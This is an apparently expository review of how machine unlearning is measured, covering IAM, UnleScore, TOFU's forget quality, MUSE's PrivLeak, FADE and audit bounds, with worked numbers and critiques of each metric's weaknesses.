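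#### Very high confidences

The conversion can exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Suppose a shadow model gives a retained photograph a confidence of 0.90, the original model 0.999 and the unlearned model 0.995. The unlearned model is only 65% of the way to the original, although both are almost certain of the label. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the response:

r = −ln(ε₁ − ln(p + ε₂)),

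typically with ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.00001. This moves the retained photograph to 87% of the way. The removed photograph in the earlier example moves from 40% to 46%.

#### One shadow model

A single shadow model gives only one response per photograph, which is not enough to estimate how much shadow models vary. IAM instead uses the variation in that model's responses across different photographs. Wang and colleagues justify this by proving that the two standard deviations have the same upper limit. With the typical settings, responses lie between −2.44 and 4.61, so neither standard deviation can exceed about 3.5. Both could be under this limit and still be very different.

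The experimental support is better. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number of shadow models from 2 to 128 improved IAM's results only slightly. The original model also mattered little. An "offline" version, which replaces the original model's response with the average response of shadow models to their own training data, did almost as well. On this data set, most of the information seems to come from comparing the unlearned model with the shadow model.

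### The 2024 version

A 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues has nearly the same title but uses different measures, which need no shadow models. It uses as its reference how the original and unlearned models behave on samples that neither was trained on.

The first measure, L-Diff, uses h, the estimated share of these unseen samples on which a model is more confident than on the sample in question:

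L-Diff = (1 + h(unlearned) − h(original)) / 2.

If the original model is more confident about a photograph than about 95% of unseen ones, h is 0.05. If unlearning makes the photograph typical of unseen ones, h rises to 0.50 and L-Diff is 0.725. A high L-Diff means more complete unlearning, the opposite of IAM's membership score. But a removed sample that ends up exactly typical cannot score above 0.75, and a sample whose h does not change scores 0.5.

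The second measure, D-Liks, compares the drop in confidence on the sample with the changes on unseen samples. UnleScore is the average of the two. Scoring 30,000 CIFAR-10 images took 11 seconds, compared with 262 for LiRA.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on five of the ten classes. They then trained it on four more, each for longer than the one before, and never on the tenth. UnleScore had a correlation of 0.83 with these six levels of exposure, while LiRA's was 0.03. This is good evidence that UnleScore can rank whole classes by exposure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the measure is much less accurate for samples removed at random, where removed and retained samples look alike.

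### Telling removed samples from retained ones

To test IAM, Wang and colleagues removed 500 random training samples, retrained the model without them, and checked whether IAM gave the removed samples lower scores than the retained ones. They repeated this for ten random forget sets and averaged each result over ten choices of a single shadow model.

The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a random retained sample scores higher than a random removed one. It also gives the AUC of a simpler attack that uses only the model's error on each sample. The last column gives results from a separate test of partial unlearning.

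| Data | Test accuracy | AUC, error alone | AUC, IAM | Rank correlation, IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 80.5% | 90.9% | 0.71 |
| CINIC-10 | 86% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 0.48 |
| Purchase records | 95% | 52.1% | 60.5% | 0.26 |

IAM did better than the simpler attack on all four data sets. But on CIFAR-10, it ranks a removed image above a retained one in about a third of pairs, so it is too unreliable for answering one person's deletion request.

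IAM does worse where the model generalises better. A CIFAR-100 model correctly classifies almost all of its training images but only 72% of new ones, so removing a training image often changes its behaviour visibly. A CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 94% of new images, and removing a training image usually changes little.

Individual samples differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained 128 shadow models and recorded their average confidence in each of 30,000 training images they had not seen. The average was at least 0.9 for 27.5% of the images and below 0.1 for 20.8%. For an image with high average confidence, the two ends of IAM's scale can be so close together that retraining noise determines whether the score is near 0 or near 1. Such images usually have low memorisation, so unlearning has little effect to remove, but IAM cannot confirm its removal.

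IAM also worked with less suitable shadow models. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 67.1% to 64.8% when the shadow model was trained on CINIC-10, though this is a mild test because CINIC-10 is an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, results stayed stable even when the shadow models had a different design and were only about 50% accurate.

### Measuring partial unlearning

When a method removes only part of a sample's effect, nobody knows the true score. Wang and colleagues constructed true scores by adding samples' effects gradually instead of removing them. They trained ten shadow models further on the original model's training data until their accuracies matched the original's, which usually took over 100 passes. They saved each model 20 times at equal intervals and gave every training sample a true score of i/20 at the i-th save.

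They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and IAM's. This correlation is 1 if both give the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On all four data sets, IAM had the highest correlation of the methods tested. UnLeak, the before-and-after attack from *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, came close, with 0.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.43 on CIFAR-10. An online version of RMIA, a recent membership inference attack, had a negative correlation on CIFAR-10 (−0.36), although its AUC was only three points below IAM's. An attack can therefore be fairly good at finding removed samples and still fail to show how much of their effect remains.

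The constructed scores assume that every sample becomes fitted at the same steady rate. But a network may fit an ordinary cat photograph within a few passes and a mislabelled one only near the end of training. At the tenth save, both are assigned a score of 0.5, although the first may be fully fitted and the second not at all. Even a perfect measure would not have a correlation of 1 with such scores, so IAM's correlation of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 may understate its accuracy.

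The test also assumes that partial unlearning resembles partial learning. An approximate method could leave a model in a state that ordinary training never passes through, for example with low confidence in the correct label but unchanged features in its earlier layers. Rank correlation also depends only on order, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.3 means the same thing for two different samples.

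### Seven methods on class removal

Wang and colleagues then used IAM to compare seven approximate methods at removing a whole class. They ran each method ten times on each of ten classes. The table gives the average membership scores from 2025. It also gives the 2024 preprint's result for the same task, which is the share of removed CIFAR-100 images that UnleScore could identify.

| Method | Retained, CIFAR-100 | Removed, CIFAR-100 | Removed, CINIC-10 | Identified in 2024, CIFAR-100 |
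|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 71.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 69.2% |
| L-CODEC | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 15.3% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 65.1% |
| Forsaken | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 58.6% |
| SSD | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| Fisher Forgetting | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

Measured by the 2025 scores, five of the seven methods had high under-unlearning on CIFAR-100, and two did on CINIC-10. L-CODEC also lowered the scores of retained CIFAR-100 images. It did worse on the purchase records, where removed samples averaged 0.54 and retained samples only 0.35, compared with 0.00 and 0.62 after retraining.

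SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, while Fisher Forgetting uses the retained samples to calculate noise that it adds to the weights. Both match retraining in the 2025 results but come last in the 2024 results. One likely reason is that the 2024 rule allowed at most one false alarm per 100,000 retained images, which means none when there are only about 30,000 training images. A single badly damaged retained image could therefore ruin a method's 2024 result, but would hardly change the averages used in 2025.

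The preprint also tested successive unlearning requests. After several methods had removed CIFAR-10's airplane class, removing the car class made the result for airplanes worse, and removing birds, cats and deer improved it again. A score measured after one request may therefore be out of date after the next.

### What the numbers mean

#### Retained samples do not score 1

Retained samples should score 1, but they average 0.81 in exactly retrained CIFAR-100 models, even though no unlearning method could have damaged them. Retraining noise makes some confidences slightly lower than the original model's, and the conversion enlarges differences between confidences near 1. The average is even lower for CINIC-10 (0.72), CIFAR-10 (0.65) and the purchase records (0.62).

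Wang and colleagues therefore set the threshold for over-unlearning at 1.5 minus the model's test accuracy, or 0.78 for CIFAR-100. They chose the constant 1.5 from seven candidates because it best separated proper unlearning from over-unlearning in tests against exactly retrained models, and left its theoretical basis to future work. The scores behind the 0.81 average have a standard deviation of 0.16. If they were normally distributed, about 40% would fall below 0.78. The real share may be smaller because scores cannot exceed 1, but the threshold would still often mistake correct retraining for over-unlearning.

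The threshold for under-unlearning is 0.1. The score is roughly the square of the position, so a removed sample can be about 30% of the way to fully fitted and still pass. In the worked example, a sample at that position has a confidence of about 0.85, compared with 0.60 under the shadow model.

#### Zero does not always match retraining

Shadow models define the lower end of the scale, and they can behave differently from a retrained model. When a whole class is removed, a retrained model has not been trained on any images of that class and has almost no confidence in it. The shadow models have been trained on other images of the class and recognise many of its members. An unlearned model exactly as confident as the shadow models would score close to 0, about 0.02 in the worked example, even though it still recognised the class. The low scores for SSD and Fisher Forgetting are therefore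 compatible with a model that still recognises some of the removed images.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If one of two nearly identical photographs stays in the retain set, a retrained model is probably still confident about the other. A shadow model's separate training data contains neither, so IAM would report under-unlearning even after perfect retraining.

IAM also cannot detect excessive removal of the forgotten sample itself, because the score cannot fall below 0. A method that forced a wrong label on an ordinary cat photograph would get a perfect result for it. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of mislabelling on UnleScore in 2024 by relabelling all airplanes as cars and training the model on the new labels. The airplanes' scores rose as if the model had unlearned them. The damage showed only in the scores of retained images, so an evaluator has to check those too.

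IAM measures how well the model fits a sample, so a low score does not rule out that the sample still affects the model's predictions on other inputs.

### Criticism and rival measures

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that an attack's failure to detect a removed sample does not show that the model has forgotten it. An approximate unlearning method may move the sample's features to a region where neither training nor unseen samples normally lie, and an attack trained on those two groups may then misclassify it.

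IAM and other attacks were tested on models retrained without a random 5% or 10% of the images, so every removed image should be classified as absent from the training data. With ResNet-18, a common image network, IAM classified about 89% of removed images correctly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The share was only 64% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a deeper version, and 41% on CINIC-10 with a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

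These results are a reason to check IAM before using it on new kinds of networks. But they do not test the argument about features, because a removed image is just another unseen image to a retrained model. Sun and colleagues also had to use a threshold to turn IAM's score into a yes-or-no answer. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, they report error rates of 87% and 64% for the two kinds of mistake. This is worse than guessing, so the threshold or another part of the set-up may have been unsuitable.

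Their own measure, SMI, treats the removed samples' features as a mixture of two groups. If Fₘ is the distribution of features for training samples and Fₙ the distribution for unseen samples, SMI finds the share ρ for which

features of removed samples ≈ (1 − ρ) × Fₘ + ρ × Fₙ.

After perfect removal ρ should be 100%, and the more accurate of SMI's two versions gave 90 to 94% for retrained models. SMI needs no shadow models, but it requires access to the network's features. It also needs about 200 removed samples for a stable result, so it can assess a large forget set but not the removal of one person's photograph. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of images removed at random, SMI gave 90% for retraining and 33% for Fisher Forgetting. Fisher Forgetting had matched retraining on class removal in IAM's test, so success at removing a class may not carry over to removing scattered samples.

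*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) uses the sample-by-sample approach to estimate privacy risk, because error rates averaged over a population do not match how differential privacy is defined.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) prefer testing the unlearning method to scoring single samples. They class IAM as a single-sample measure and object that such scores cannot be compared with a proven guarantee. Their auditor produces a lower bound on the ε in such a guarantee.

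The auditor sets aside several batches of data and randomly chooses half of them. It trains a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, applies the unlearning method to those batches, and then tries to tell from the unlearned model which ones they were. It may skip batches it is unsure about. If the method satisfies the guarantee for ε, with δ = 0, the unlearned model differs from the same retrained model by at most ε, whichever batches were chosen. The unlearned models from any two choices therefore differ from each other by at most 2ε, which limits how often the auditor can guess correctly. If the auditor exceeds this limit over repeated runs, the true ε must be larger than claimed.

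The resulting limits on ε were very small for methods with proven guarantees, but often exceeded 50 for methods without them, including fine-tuning and gradient ascent. An ε of 50 would allow one kind of model to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so it offers no protection in practice. A large limit is stronger evidence against a method than a high IAM score because it comes with a stated chance of error. But the auditor has to run training and unlearning many times, and the result does not show which samples still affect a deployed model.

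### A test on Llama-2

Wang and colleagues also applied IAM to Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained the released model further on BBC news articles published after its release, with about a third of the text as the forget set. They made the retrained model by training the released Llama-2 on only the remaining articles. The shadow model was CroissantLLM, a smaller model with a different design and different training data.

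A language model gives a probability to each successive word or piece of a word. IAM uses the geometric mean of these probabilities as the confidence in a passage. This confidence is much lower than an image classifier's, typically 0.03 to 0.1 for text from the training data and below 0.03 for new text. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the confidence p with 1 − p in the response, so that the conversion stretches the low end of the scale. Because this reverses the direction of the final score, they subtracted that score from 1.

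IAM distinguished retained passages from removed ones with an AUC of 93.6%, compared with 93.0% for LiRA and 87.5% for the model's error alone. A classifier using only the passages' words reached 54.1%, so wording alone barely distinguished the two groups. For partial unlearning, IAM and RMIA both had a rank correlation of 0.51. IAM's advantage over other attacks is therefore very small here.

They next tried two ways of hiding knowledge without changing the model's weights. One was a prompt instructing the model to respond as if it did not know the BBC articles. The other placed a corrupted copy of each passage before the original. The table gives the average membership scores.

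| Model | Retained passages | Removed passages |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Prompt to deny knowledge | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Corrupted copy in front | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Neither trick lowered the scores of the removed passages towards 0.33, so IAM correctly showed that the model was still fitted to them. However, under the 0.1 threshold used for images, the retrained model's own score would make even exact retraining count as under-unlearning. CroissantLLM may also be too different from Llama-2 to show how Llama-2 would respond to an article it had never seen.

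The prompt test also measures only the probability of the original text. A model that refuses every question about an article can still give its exact wording a high probability. Another model may still answer questions about the events in the article even though it no longer gives that wording a high probability.

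## What takes the place of prediction agreement for language models?

Cao and Yang's measure counts matching predictions, but a language model writes open text, and two answers can mean the same thing without matching. A language model also has no fixed list of possible outputs, unlike a classifier. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that unlearning may change a classifier's output from *cat* to *dog* without changing the list of possible outputs.

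Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, give an example of how poorly matching works for text. They trained three models on the same data with different seeds, then asked each for the profession of an invented author's father. None had seen anything about this author. The table converts the published scores for three of the answers into probabilities.

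| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| A respected dermatologist in Taiwan | 2% | 0.6% | 14% |

Based on the ten answers Cho and colleagues list, models A and B would write the same sentence only about 8% of the time, even though both are correctly retrained. An answer of "in Taipei" from one and "in Taiwan" from the other would also count as a disagreement.

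The retrained reference model is also harder to obtain. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that developers often lack the computing power, the original training pipeline or detailed records of where the data came from. Even with a retrained model, the result can be confusing, because a model retrained without one document can still learn the same fact from copies, paraphrases or independent sources.

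### TOFU: invented authors and a statistical test

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided repeated facts and most of the computation needed for retraining by inventing the people to forget. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The fictitious authors in the first attempt had similar lives and book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", details a model might have guessed. The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' professions and other details in advance.

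They then fine-tuned existing language models on these answers, that is, trained them further on a small data set. Since the authors do not exist, the earlier training could not have included them. The retrained model is the same starting model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, so only the last stage of training, which takes the least compute, has to be repeated.

To compare the models, Maini and colleagues use the *truth ratio*, which is calculated for each question:

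truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer.

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. The correct answer is a paraphrase, because training on one wording makes that wording unusually probable. For example, one question is about the genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. If a model gives the correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model with no information about the author might give every answer 0.4, for a ratio of 1.

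The evaluator calculates the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. For each threshold, it computes the share of each model's ratios that fall below the threshold, and D is the largest gap between the two shares. The *forget quality* is the test's p-value, roughly the probability of a gap of at least D if both sets came from the same distribution. Many later papers report its base-10 logarithm, so the best possible score is 0.

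The test easily detects a model that has unlearned nothing. For a forget set of 20 authors, the original model's p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Maini and colleagues found p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when they compared models that had never trained on the tested questions. None of the four simple unlearning methods they tried in 2024 reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set.

#### What a high p-value can miss

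A low p-value is good evidence that two models differ, but a high one may only mean that there were too few questions. With n questions for each model, the test finds a difference at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √(2/n).

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 |

Suppose the truth ratio is below 0.5 for 4 of 40 questions in the retrained model and 16 of 40 in the unlearned one. The unlearned model clearly favours the correct answer on 12 more questions, but it passes because the gap of 0.30 gives a p-value of about 0.055. If the proportions were the same but there were 400 questions, the p-value would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the model would fail. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes.

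The test also doesn't match the ratios by question, so the two sets could look alike even if the unlearned model retained information about one author and had been damaged on questions about another.

Maini and colleagues warn that a model that writes gibberish can get a high forget quality, because it assigns about equally low probabilities to correct and incorrect answers. So they also report *model utility*, which combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. They chose one retrained model and a single test because comparing hundreds of models, as in the NeurIPS competition, would take too much compute for language models.

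#### Dependence on the chosen answers

*Replay What Matters* (2026) still reports forget quality, but its truth ratio uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities instead of the ordinary average. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same questions.

Cho and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that the test can miss answers the model still gives word for word. They used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a model with eight billion parameters, which raised the logarithmic score from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked about one of these authors, the unlearned model still repeated verbatim that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The test missed this because it used paraphrased answers. With the original answers, the score fell to −31.05.

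That last number can't be quite right as described, because with 40 questions per model the lowest possible p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²³, or −22.7 on the logarithmic scale. A score of −5.03 also fails the 5% threshold, which is at −1.3, so anyone applying the test strictly would have rejected this model anyway. The example is still a good reason not to treat an improved score as partial forgetting.

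Cho and colleagues propose FADE, a measure that doesn't depend on prepared answers. Both models write 100 answers to each question, and the evaluator calculates how probable each answer is under both models. If R is the retrained model and U the unlearned one, then

FADE = average of ln(P_R/P_U) over R's answers + average of ln(P_U/P_R) over U's answers.

FADE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one by measuring the KL divergence in both directions, over whole answers instead of labels. The researchers also measured FADE between models retrained with different seeds, which gives the value expected from retraining noise.

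None of the five unlearning methods they tested came close to that level, and two of them moved the model further away as unlearning continued. For the question about the father's profession, the unlearned models gave each of the ten listed answers a probability of about one in a million or less. Some repeated a single word, and one tended to reply that it didn't know. A retrained model instead makes a plausible guess.

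FADE is closer to the original idea of completeness than forget quality is. But like other distances from a retrained model, it can also be high because unlearning damaged the model or taught it to refuse.

### MUSE: privacy leakage relative to retraining

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real texts. One forget set contains BBC articles published after the release of Llama-2, the same kind of material Wang and colleagues used to test IAM. Another contains the Harry Potter books, and for this set Lee, Huang and colleagues chose a starting model that had not been trained on the books. As in TOFU, the original and retrained models differ only in their fine-tuning data.

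MUSE measures how well a model continues a passage it was supposed to forget word for word, how well it answers questions about the passage, and whether a membership inference attack can detect that it trained on the passage. The attack uses the probabilities the model assigns to the least probable words in a text, which are usually still fairly high if the model trained on that text.

The attack compares the forget set with similar texts that the model never saw. Its AUC is close to 0 if the forgotten texts clearly look like training data, 0.5 if the two groups look the same, and close to 1 if the forgotten texts look even less familiar than unseen ones. The privacy-leakage score relates this to the retrained model:

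PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

A negative score means the model under-unlearned the texts it was meant to forget, and a positive score means it over-unlearned them. Lee and colleagues count scores from −5% to 5% as a success. The table gives some of their 2024 results for the news articles. Text overlap is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

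| Model | Continuing forgotten text | Answers on forgotten text | PrivLeak | Answers on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO, kept close to original on retained text | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

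Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the forgotten text but limits how far the model moves from the original. Gradient ascent has the best privacy score of the unlearning methods, but only because it damages the model so badly that the model can no longer answer questions about any of the articles.

The retrained model's overlap with the forgotten articles is well above zero, since it can guess some of the words. MUSE nevertheless treats lower overlap as better, even below the retrained model's level. Yoon and colleagues object that this rewards a model for outputting nothing rather than for resembling the retrained model. PrivLeak avoids this problem because it penalises deviation from the retrained model in either direction.

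The score has other problems. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a model with an AUC of 0.50, where the attack does no better than guessing, would score about 6% and count as over-unlearned. Scores can range from −100% to about 113%, so equally large errors in opposite directions don't get equal scores. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that the attack's results depend on how the evaluator splits the texts and can vary greatly between random samples.

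### Testing the measures themselves

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 measures on 30 models trained with information about 20 TOFU authors, in various forms, and 30 trained without it. A measure's faithfulness is the AUC with which it separates the two groups.

Researchers also tested whether the scores of about 400 unlearned models held up after they stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no information, or trained the models on the forgotten data again. If a supposedly forgotten fact returns at lower precision, or the model relearns the data unusually fast, the measure had indicated success too early.

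| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to lower precision | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Overlap with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership attack used in MUSE | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly, did best overall. The truth ratio was the most faithful measure but did poorly on relearning. These results are for the truth ratio itself, not the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so they don't remove the problem of small forget sets. Each of the 60 models had either trained on the information or not, so faithfulness doesn't show how well a measure detects partial removal.

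When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods, the order depended on how they combined the scores. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that process images as well as text. It compares ten unlearning methods and checks whether common measures can distinguish removal from superficial suppression.

Other benchmarks have no retrained model to compare against. Yoon and colleagues mention RWKU, which tests whether a model still reveals facts about real people and other entities, and WMDP, which uses questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Both measure how well a method suppresses knowledge. Some later papers use TOFU without its retrained model and count unlearning as successful when the correct answer no longer appears.

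### Does the order of training matter?

Large language models are trained in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safe behaviour. Yu and colleagues argue that this staged training makes Retrain Equivalence impossible for a common class of unlearning methods. These methods are *local*, meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set, and they ignore the order in which the model learned its data.

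The mathematical argument uses linear regression, and a model with a single weight w is enough to see how it works. Suppose the forget set contains one sample with input x and target y. Gradient ascent with step size η changes the weight to

w + 2ηx(xw − y).

Two models that learned the same data in different orders start with slightly different weights. When we subtract one update from the other, y cancels out, so the difference between the weights grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηx² at every step. If this factor is 1.1 and the weights start out 0.1 apart, they differ by 0.26 after ten steps and by almost 12 after 50. The two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model, so at least one of them fails.

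One objection is that the retrained model also has a training order. Comparing each unlearned model with a model retrained in the same order gives two references. The argument still works after enough unlearning steps, because the references stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. But it establishes little about short runs, and developers normally stop gradient ascent early because long runs destroy the model.

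Yu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, one each on instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and then used the same methods to unlearn the refusals.

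The versions soon diverged. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on math problems differed by 24 percentage points between versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 28 points between versions of the largest Qwen model. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In a smaller experiment with six training orders, the researchers unlearned one wording of an unsafe answer. With four of the orders, the model kept a different wording of the same answer, and with the other two it lost both.

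This is good evidence that training order affects local unlearning, but weaker evidence about the distance from retraining, because the researchers compared the unlearned models only with each other. They also made only one model for each order, so part of the difference may be retraining noise, though noise alone is unlikely to explain why the most recent data was consistently the slowest to unlearn.

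The impossibility result doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or come with a proven guarantee. Four of the NPO and gradient ascent variants in MUSE are outside it because they also use the retain set. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowing the training order, and it matches retraining.

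### Removing data or removing knowledge

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of specified data, with retraining as the standard. They argue mainly that this goal is well defined, because a list of documents specifies exactly what to remove. If the goal is instead to make a model forget how to make a bomb, someone must decide how much ordinary chemistry it may keep, and people will draw that line differently.

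Retraining can also be the stricter standard. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. After an order to remove the solutions, the model could refuse every problem in that data set and still keep the skill. Comparing it on new problems with a model retrained without the solutions would reveal this. Under this standard, the model may keep the skill only if the retrained model has it too.

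The case against retraining is that it often doesn't achieve what people want from removal. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws a very similar character. Retraining removes the effect of particular items, but it can't target a concept that the model pieces together from many other items. A retrained model may also invent an answer, such as the videographer and the dermatologist in the earlier example. If the question were about a real person, a confident false answer could be worse than a refusal.

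Yoon and colleagues accept both points but regard refusals and accuracy as separate goals, which need their own names and tests. Triantafillou and colleagues instead keep a retrained reference for both kinds of removal. For specific samples, the reference is the usual retrained model. For a concept or behaviour, it is a model retrained without S_full, the set of all training samples that show it, including those missing from the forget set.

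The difference matters for a fact that appears in three documents, when the owner of one document withdraws it.

| Aim | Reference | Correct result when asked about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the one document | Retrained without that document | Probably still answers correctly |
| Remove the fact | Retrained without all three | Guesses, or infers the answer from other data |
| Keep the fact from users | None | Does not reveal it |

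A membership inference attack suits the first aim but not the second. It might find no trace of the withdrawn document even though the model can still state the fact, which it learned from the other two documents.

The first reference is the right one for the document's owner, since the other two documents aren't theirs to withdraw. For a dangerous skill, neither reference may be enough. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that some general abilities come from so many different samples that no sensible S_full exists. Even where one does, a model retrained without it may infer the dangerous information from what remains, or a user may supply the missing part. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that instructions in a prompt can restore removed knowledge even after exact unlearning. So even if a model closely matches a retrained one, a developer who wants to prevent misuse has to test what users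 can get it to do, including with such prompts.
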